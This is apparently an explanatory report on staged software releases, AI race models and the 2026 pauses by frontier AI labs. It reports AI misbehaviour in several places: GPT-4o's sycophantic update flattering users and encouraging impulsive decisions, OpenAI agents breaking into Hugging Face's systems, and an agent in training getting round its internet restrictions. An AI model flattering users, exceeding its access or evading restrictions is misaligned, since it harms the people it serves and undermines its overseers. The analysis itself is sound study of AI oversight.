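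CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new file required the sensor to check 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor looked for the twenty-first, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. A separate checking program had approved the file because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21.

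Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard for the last item, which allowed any value, so the sensor never had to read that item. The first four files of this type, which CrowdStrike had released in March and April without trouble, also used a wildcard there. Those releases gave CrowdStrike confidence in the new file, though none of them had tested the part that failed.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor software in stages, first inside the company and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike sent these smaller content updates to everyone at once, and customers couldn't delay them. An insurer could leave the same gap by releasing each new claims model in stages but changing the model's written instructions for every claim at once.

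If 1% of the affected machines had received the file first, and CrowdStrike had checked them before continuing, the number of crashes would have been about

8,500,000 × 0.01 = 85,000

The other 8.4 million machines would have kept running. This assumes that CrowdStrike would have noticed the crashes before widening the release. That seems likely, since crashed sensors stop reporting back, but the first stage would have had to last long enough for a person or an automated system to check. The choice of machines also matters, because crashing 85,000 machines in hospitals could do far more harm than crashing the same number spread across offices.

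Security companies have good reason to send updates quickly, since attackers can exploit any delay. But this update was meant to gather information about possible new attack methods, so waiting an hour would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike has since started releasing content updates in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when to receive them. It could still keep a faster route for responding to attacks already under way, with stricter rules about who may use it.

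### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, who liked it. The update also made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

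Before the release, automated tests of the model and the trial with users generally gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The trial was a poor check on the training because both used the same kind of evidence. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a trial that counts such ratings makes the update look like an improvement. A larger trial with the same measure would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of the model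 changes over time.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, which left little time to learn from a partial release. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours and could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

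The company promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as a reason to block a launch, even when it can't measure the problem precisely and the user trial looks good. That would give testers' doubts more weight, but somebody would have to decide how strong a doubt must be to block a launch. An insurer could require a written answer whenever two experienced adjusters object to a release, and let the risk officer postpone the release if the answer is weak. It should also be wary of customer ratings, since customers will rate a system highly if it overpays them.

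### What DORA found about AI and software delivery

The Knight, CrowdStrike and OpenAI cases show how particular releases failed, but not whether AI makes software less stable in general. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has looked for a pattern in large surveys of technology workers. It measures *throughput*, which includes how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users. It measures instability by the share of releases that fail and need immediate repair, and by the amount of unplanned work to fix faults users have found.

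DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. About 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that the link between AI and throughput had become positive, but AI was still linked to greater instability.

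DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. His explanation fits the results, but the survey can't show that it is correct. The two editions measured outcomes differently and surveyed different groups of people, so some of the change from 2024 to 2025 might come from the method or the sample rather than better tools.

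The link between AI and instability might not be causal either. A company in a hurry may adopt AI and also cut its testing. A team with unreliable old software may turn to AI because it has so many faults to fix. Respondents also judge their own team's performance, and heavy AI users may notice different problems. Statistical adjustments can account for some of these differences, but only those the researchers measured. A stronger study would give AI tools to randomly chosen teams, then use the companies' own records to compare their failures with those of teams without the tools.

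AI could also reduce stability without writing worse code. Suppose a team has a monthly error budget of 43.2 minutes and each release uses an average of 2 minutes. With 20 releases a month, the team uses 40 minutes and stays within budget. If AI helps the team make 30, they use 60 minutes, even though the releases are no worse than before. To stay within budget, the average release could use at most 1.44 minutes. Releasing more often wouldn't by itself raise the share of releases that fail, but overworking reviewers might.

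DORA's June 2026 report on the returns from AI describes a similar strain. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), the report warns that productivity often dips at first while people learn the tools and check the extra code, and that testing and approval then become bottlenecks. A company that buys AI coding tools should therefore expand its testing at the same time, even if the code is no worse.

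### What a small release can't reveal

A small release, like a pilot, can't reveal the slow loss of adjusters' skills. While the system handles 5% of claims, adjusters still decide the other 95%, so their skills start to decline only after the insurer widens the release. The insurer would have to test the adjusters separately, for instance by measuring every six months how quickly and how well they decide a day's claims without the system.

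Rare faults can go unnoticed in a pilot and may appear only after the release widens. If a fault affects one claim in 100,000, it will appear about once in 40 years in a 1% release that handles ten claims each working day. At full scale, it will appear about every five months. Engineers can test for such faults with artificial claims, but they have to imagine the problem first.

A small release also can't show what happens when everyone uses a system. A website may work well until heavy traffic overloads it, and the trading programs in the Flash Crash caused trouble by reacting to each other. The insurer can simulate a storm that produces ten times the usual number of claims, but it will find it much harder to simulate customers who have learned which words get a claim paid, or nine competitors that use the same model.

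For some dangers, even the first stage of a release reaches too many people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and one in a million would use a new capability to plan a serious attack. A release to a random 1% of users would reach 5 million people, including about five who would misuse it. The developer would do better to start with people whose identity and purpose it has checked, even though a random group would be a fairer sample.

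An AI agent can also cause harm before it is released to the public, as incidents in laboratories' own tests have shown. If engineers give it internet access during an evaluation, it can reach other people's computers. Limits on what it can reach, and a way to cut it off, therefore have to be in place before the first test.

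## Deciding how fast to go when rivals may not slow down

The insurer's staged release takes at least six and a half months to reach every claim. If a competitor launches everywhere in the first month, some managers will say that waiting achieves nothing because somebody else will do it anyway.

A firm can have a good reason to move quickly if its rivals won't slow down. In the model of lost demand, a firm that held back alone ended up worse off, and most of the benefit went to its rivals. But the argument depends on what rivals would do if the firm waited, and people who use it often assume they know. Economists and philosophers have studied the problem most closely for companies racing to build powerful AI.

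### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

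A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

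s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, each team chooses a safety level of 40%, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams and the same values, each chooses complete safety. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking a risk.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
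|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information adds to the danger because it helps teams judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety more if that capability is low. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to complete safety. The race is therefore most dangerous when the top two teams are close in capability.

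These patterns have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is more likely to be skilled. With μ at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a failed release can delay it longer than the checks that would have caught the fault. More importantly, each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if the rival doesn't.

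### When both rivals share the disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the end of a race, when either of two rivals could deploy a very powerful AI. The AI is worth *V* if it works safely, which it does with probability *π*, and deploying it costs *I*. If it fails, ruin costs each rival *D*, whoever deployed it. *S* is the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The two payoffs are:

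leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected cost of ruin is the same in both lines. When a firm compares leading with following, it cancels out, and leading is better once V exceeds

private threshold = I/[(1 − 2S) × π]

A planner who adds the two payoffs together counts the ruin twice, and deploys only when V exceeds

social threshold = [I + 2 × (1 − π) × D]/π

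Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safety is 90%, ruin would cost each firm 100, and the winner takes everything. The private threshold is 10/0.9, or about 11, and the social threshold is 30/0.9, or about 33. A firm with no rival that counted only its own loss from ruin would wait until the AI was worth about 22.

Tan calls the range between 11 and 22 the "suicide region". At a value of 15, for example, the leader expects 13.5 − 10 − 10 = −6.5, while the follower expects −10. Each firm would rather lead than follow, even though leading loses money on average.

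But a firm that waits expects −10 only if its rival deploys, and if neither deploys, both get 0. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, and contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds its fire can survive. With the same numbers, the nuclear formula gives a threshold of 22 instead of 11, and the whole difference comes from assuming that the rival will go ahead.

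Suppose instead that the firm puts the chance of the rival deploying at *q*. Waiting is worth −10 × q and deploying is worth −6.5, so the firm should deploy only if *q* is above 65%. The size of the disaster now also matters. If each firm would lose 1,000 in a disaster, deploying is worth −96.5 and waiting is worth −100 × q, so the firm should deploy only if it is more than 96.5% sure that its rival will.

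An insurer's position is different, because a faulty claims system mainly harms the insurer that uses it and that insurer's customers. Waiting may lose an insurer some business, but if a competitor's system fails, the insurer that waited still has its adjusters and can take on the competitor's customers.

### Whether a smaller disaster would stop the race

Tan predicts, contrary to what many people expect, that a serious but survivable AI accident wouldn't frighten companies into slowing down, because it would only persuade them that *D* is larger, and *D* doesn't affect the private threshold.

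This is right for a firm that is certain its rival will deploy. A firm that is only 80% sure would deploy if ruin meant a loss of 100 but wait if it meant a loss of 1,000, so an accident that raised its estimate of the loss could lead it to wait.

An accident could also show that the technology is less safe than people thought, which would raise the private threshold because that threshold does depend on *π*. If both firms lower their estimate of the chance of safety from 90% to 50%, the threshold rises from 11 to 20. If the AI were worth 15, even a firm certain that its rival will deploy would then prefer not to lead. The effect is weaker when the AI is worth far more. If it were worth 1,000, such a firm would still want to lead unless the chance of safety fell below 1%.

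Fear can also speed up a race. Suppose each firm believes that its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%. Each then sees deploying first as a way to protect the world from the other's AI, and the threshold in Tan's formula falls from 11 to 5.6. If an accident doubled their estimate of the harm ruin would do, the threshold would fall to zero. The effect of an accident therefore depends on what the firms learn from it, which Tan's model can't predict.

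Tan accepts that an accident could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs. In the example, giving the loser a third of the prize would raise the private threshold to the social one. The threshold would rise by the same amount if the leader were liable for 200, twice the cost of ruin to each firm, should its AI prove unsafe. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as security.

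The requirement is smaller for the scheme Tan describes in words, in which a firm deposits money in advance and loses it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Under the formula, the firm pays only in the 10% of cases where the AI is unsafe, so a liability of 200 has the same effect as a deposit of 20 that the firm is certain to lose if it deploys without a certificate. However, the scheme requires someone who can tell which systems deserve a certificate.

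### When firms can pace each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), models two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that people can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed *g*. Only while the more capable firm is above the threshold is there a hazard *λ* of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

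A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both race at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace themselves to stay exactly on the threshold, it grows at g × (α − β), with no risk of disaster.

Suppose the discount rate *r* is 10% a year, α − β is 4%, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard is constant above it. Starting on the threshold, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth:

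both pace = 1/[r − g × (α − β)] = 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = $12.50

both race = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] = 1/(0.06 + λ)

Pacing together is worth more than racing together when the hazard is above 2% a year. Yet this doesn't by itself end the race, because neither firm can choose for both. Fudenberg and Koh look for *equilibria*, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy, and find two cutoffs:

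- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- Between that and (1 − g) × α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

The upper cutoff requires a value for α. If α is 8% and β is 4%, the cutoffs are 2% and 4%.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
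| 1% | $12.50 | $14.29 | Racing |
| 3% | $12.50 | $11.11 | Either |
| 5% | $12.50 | $9.09 | Pacing |

At 3%, a firm that paces against a rival that races forever gets only $7.69, but it would get $14.29 if it could race against a rival that paces forever. It holds back only because the rival would notice and start racing too, leaving each with about $11.11. So "If we wait, someone else will do it" is true in the equilibrium where both firms race and false in the one where both pace, although the technology and the danger are the same.

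The cutoffs reflect how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. Going from full speed to the threshold's speed loses it 4% a year, or 2% if its rival slows too. Once the hazard is above 4%, avoiding it is worth more than the growth lost by slowing alone, so a leader on the threshold would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 75% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%, and a 3% hazard would be enough to rule out permanent racing. Money spent on safety research can change how fast firms want to go and also make a given level of capability less dangerous.

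But delay can make pacing impossible. If two tied firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a 3% hazard, pausing is worthwhile for them only if safety catches up in less than about 2.6 years. If it would take longer, they race even under the pacing strategy.

A choice that suits the firms can also be very bad for everyone else. With a hazard of 1% a year, both firms prefer to race, and the chance of a disaster within 50 years is 39%. In weighing that risk, the firms count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about some of the harm to society.

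The model has only two firms, and both know where the threshold is. Real laboratories disagree about how much capability is safe, so one could sincerely believe it was keeping to a safe pace while its rivals thought it was racing.

### Hidden capability

An AI company can develop a system for months before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this in their model as a lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that stops pacing can then race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. If the lag is a year and safety advances at half the firm's full speed, the firm gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work, and keeps it even if the rival races from then on.

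With the same numbers as before, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is no longer than this:

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.2% | 1.3 years |
| 2.5% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 8.2 years |
| 4% or more | Any |

These lags are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If all the yearly rates were ten times higher, the limit of 8.2 years would fall to about ten months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, follow their internal research.

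This advice seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The models differ in what firms can do with the information. In the 2013 model, a team learns how close its rival is and makes a single choice, whereas in the 2026 model a firm learns whether its rival has kept their agreement and can respond. An evaluator who reports only whether each laboratory is within an agreed limit would show firms whether their rivals are complying but reveal little about how close those rivals are.

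Being able to see a rival stop may still not be enough. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms with this preference in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the hazard rises with capability and ends when both firms have stopped.

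With the profit rates used above, both firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 4%. In equilibrium, the leading firm continues until the hazard reaches 8%, even if each firm can see immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops earlier can't restart, so it can't punish a rival that continues. This suggests that a pause may be easier to maintain if the participants can end it.

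Distrust makes matters worse. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium in a simpler version of the model ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, initial improvements in detection speed can also do harm. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, so neither goes first. Stopping early becomes safe again only when detection is very fast.

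### High-frequency trading

Share traders compete on speed in a way that economists can measure. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. When a futures price moves in Chicago, the prices that traders have posted for related shares in New York are briefly out of date. Fast traders try to deal at the old prices before the people who posted them can cancel, a practice economists call *latency arbitrage*.

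In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim found that competition had raised the speed needed to win these opportunities without making them smaller or rarer. For one well-known pair of investments, a typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011. A firm that stopped buying faster equipment would have lost this business to its rivals, who would have kept racing.

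Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) estimated the cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, their data covered 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015 and included failed orders, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, usually lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races added about 0.5 basis points to the cost of trading, or $50 on a $1 million trade and around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

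Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. A trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Traders would have to compete on price instead of speed. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued that such auctions would make small flash crashes less likely.

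Batch auctions end the race without requiring any trader to hold back or trust the others, but exchanges have been slow to adopt them. The head of the SEC named them in 2014 as one way to reduce the advantage of speed. As of 2020, all 13 American stock exchanges still traded continuously, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020). Some exchanges have made smaller changes. IEX delays orders by 350 millionths of a second but still processes them one at a time, and what is now Cboe Europe added periodic auctions in 2015 alongside its continuous market. In 2020, Taiwan's exchange replaced its auctions, held every few seconds, with continuous trading.

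Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so ending the race would cost them revenue. *Batch Auctions Could Combat HFT* (Flanagan, 2014) reports an objection to the design itself from Sviatoslav Rosov, an analyst at the CFA Institute, who thought its strictest form would need every exchange to hold perfectly synchronised auctions. Budish answered that each exchange would only be responsible for ending latency arbitrage on its own market. FIA EPTA, an association of trading firms, told Markets Media that the free market, rather than a regulator, should choose how products trade. That argument is weak if the exchanges and fast traders who make the choice profit from the race.

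An insurance regulator could copy the idea by approving automated claims systems twice a year. An insurer that finished its tests three weeks before a rival would get an earlier approval only about one time in nine. Some firms would rush to meet each deadline, and the EU AI Act's fixed dates may encourage the same behavior. Delay would also harm the public more than it does in share trading, where saving a few millionths of a second has almost no value to anyone but the traders.

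### Testing a claim of competitive necessity

A board should find out how close the rival is to launching before accepting that competition leaves no choice. Live customers and signed contracts are better evidence than press releases. If the rival needs another nine months, the insurer can finish its staged release first without losing customers. A company that tells investors it is a year ahead can't credibly tell its regulator that it has no time for three months of tests.

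If the rival is close, the insurer should next estimate how much it would lose by coming second. In the earlier comparison, the pilot was better than immediate deployment unless the delay reduced the insurer's gains by more than about $19 million. A manager who wants to skip the pilot because of competition should be able to show that the insurer would lose customers worth at least that much and couldn't win them back.

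The board also needs to know whether the rival would go ahead if the firm waited. The rival's managers may be telling their own board that they have to hurry because of this firm. Their response the last time a competitor postponed a launch gives some indication of what they would do. In the earlier example where each firm lost 100 in the event of ruin, deploying made sense only if a firm was more than 65% sure its rival would go ahead, and a worse disaster raised that threshold. A vague sense that other firms are deploying is therefore not enough to justify going ahead.

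Whether rivals keep holding back depends on how soon each would notice if another stopped. For example, insurers could tell their regulator what share of claims they decide automatically, and the regulator could publish the figures every month. An insurer might then keep its share at 25% for as long as its competitors did the same. Competitors that privately agree to limit a service may break competition law, so it would be safer for the regulator to set the limit.

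Even when the rival is close, would go ahead anyway, and can't be monitored, the insurer has to match only the services its customers would switch to get. If that is same-day payment of travel claims, it can automate those claims now, leave disability claims with its adjusters, and keep paying for a fallback.

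## Keeping to a pause when delay costs revenue

The insurer decided in advance to stop its release if the system wrongly refused 4% of claims. Suppose the figure reaches 4.1% after the system has taken over every claim. Sending the work back to the adjusters would give up $2 million a month in savings that the chief executive has already promised to shareholders. The repair could take three months, so the managers who set the limit now have a $6 million incentive to decide that 4.1% is close enough.

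Frontier AI laboratories face the same temptation with much more money at stake. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both paused work and held back models. Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time that year.

### What makes a pause credible

Anyone can announce a pause. Five features make it more likely that a company will keep to one:

- A trigger stated beforehand, for the same reason that a pilot needs its measure of success chosen in advance.
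- A defined scope. A laboratory can stop selling a model while its own engineers go on using it, or stop one training run and start another.
- Conditions for restart. If the company sets only a date, work resumes on that date whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. If the condition is that managers feel satisfied, they can feel satisfied whenever a rival launches something.
- Outside checks, because a laboratory could otherwise go on training a new model in secret.
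- People with authority to refuse release, whose pay and jobs don't depend on the launch.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Until February 2026, it included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version without the pledge took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

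One company's restraint may mostly benefit its rivals, which is a reasonable argument for the change. But the new exception could cover nearly every case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so if a few months isn't a significant lead, Anthropic will almost never have one.

The new policy relies more on published goals and reports. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals Anthropic has completed or substantially changed. One was to build an internal method that finds ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and reported that it had finished in October. The archive makes it harder for Anthropic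 to weaken a goal unnoticed, but doesn't prevent it from weakening one.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first long pause followed an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

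In September, an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused the remaining training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic had its own incidents, and disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

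The last four rows of the table come from Amodei's essay of 30 November.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Training of models for deployment | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's judgement |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Outside cyber tests, riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's judgement |
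| OpenAI, September | An agent got round its internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Open-ended | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal safety tests | Public release | Open-ended | OpenAI's judgement |
| Anthropic, new frontier models | Misuse filters below its own standard | General release | Open-ended | Better filters |
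| Anthropic, one frontier model | Need for more testing | Full use by its own staff | Unspecified | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic, next model | No incident | Pre-training | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfaction with safety and security progress |
| Anthropic, every new frontier model | End of training | Use in research on more capable models | 14 days | None beyond the 14 days |

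Only the 14-day hold has both a trigger and an end that the company fixed in advance. Open-ended pauses aren't necessarily worse, because nobody knows how long it will take to fix a fault they don't yet understand. But when OpenAI alone decides whether it is confident enough to restart, outsiders can't tell whether it restarted because the safeguards worked or because Google had released a better model.

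GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that someone inside a laboratory can stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company halted the release on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI heeded these concerns, after overruling its testers' doubts about the flattering update of April 2025, but it isn't clear whether any of the researchers had a formal right to refuse the release or whether they simply persuaded the executives.

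### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic published its S-1, the description of its business and risks that an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and thinks AI might kill everyone, Anthropic told investors that it would bring in outside evaluators on its own, but that other measures to slow AI development had to apply across the industry. It also described a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

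The filing's list of risks includes cyberattacks, liability for harm that Anthropic's models cause, and blackmail by models that nobody controls. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much it would pay for safety. His criticism is fair, but lawyers write these documents partly to protect the company from shareholders' lawsuits, so they have good reason not to promise a costly pause that Anthropic might later decide against. The filing is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's binding commitments than of what it would choose to do.

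Judging by its accounts, Anthropic can afford a short pause. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141 billion it had raised. It reported a loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of the year, but $72 billion of that came from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments. These charges grow as the company's value rises. Its operations brought in more cash than they used.

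A long pause would be harder because Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing to pay for its computing contracts. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of those deals. It owes $252 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, $450 billion is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, and the company also has to pay its staff and other suppliers. Mowshowitz himself puts all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

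New shareholders have little power to force Anthropic to end a pause. The founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it. So if the founders wanted to end a pause early, neither the public shareholders nor the trust could reliably stop them.

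### What six weeks of delay costs

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $1.3 billion a week, or $7.8 billion over six weeks. A six-week delay to a new model would cost that much only if customers stopped paying for the old models in the meantime.

Existing products keep selling during a delay, so the company loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought. Suppose the new model would raise revenue by 10%, or $130 million a week. A six-week delay would then cost $780 million, a tenth of the company's existing revenue over that period. If the model would raise revenue by 40%, the delay would cost about $3.1 billion.

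Some customers may also leave for a rival and not come back. If customers who bring in 5% of revenue left for a year, Anthropic would lose another $3.4 billion. With a 10% improvement, the delay would have to drive away customers who bring in about a tenth of revenue for a year before the total loss reached $7.8 billion.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth mainly to a period when several of its models were unpopular and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Customers who switched providers because of a model's quality could switch again if a new model is late.

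A training pause can also save or even earn money, because the freed chips may be able to serve customers. In September OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A laboratory turning customers away would recover part of the cost of a pause by selling them the freed capacity.

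Shareholders didn't seem to expect a large loss from Anthropic's delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. Other news could have moved the price, and the shares had fallen below their initial $83 the week before.

Outside checks also reduce the penalty needed to deter a laboratory from secretly breaking a pause. If breaking it would earn the laboratory $780 million and outsiders have a one-in-four chance of noticing, the penalty has to exceed $3.1 billion. If an evaluator inside the company raises the chance to 80%, a penalty of about $1 billion is enough. The pauses in the table carry no fines, so the only penalty is lost trust among employees, customers and officials.

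### Amodei's two essays

Amodei first called for slower progress on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving systems might do if they were more capable. He thought a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

His account of what a laboratory would do with extra time is one of the better parts of the essay. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He asked for evaluators inside every frontier company, then for limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then for coordination with other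 governments, including China's, but he didn't propose to stop training. Of these measures, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

On 30 November, five weeks after the filing, Anthropic slowed down alone after all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

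Anthropic's main delay is to pre-training, which it moved from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the decision, and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following.

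He also disclosed two delays to finished models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its controls.

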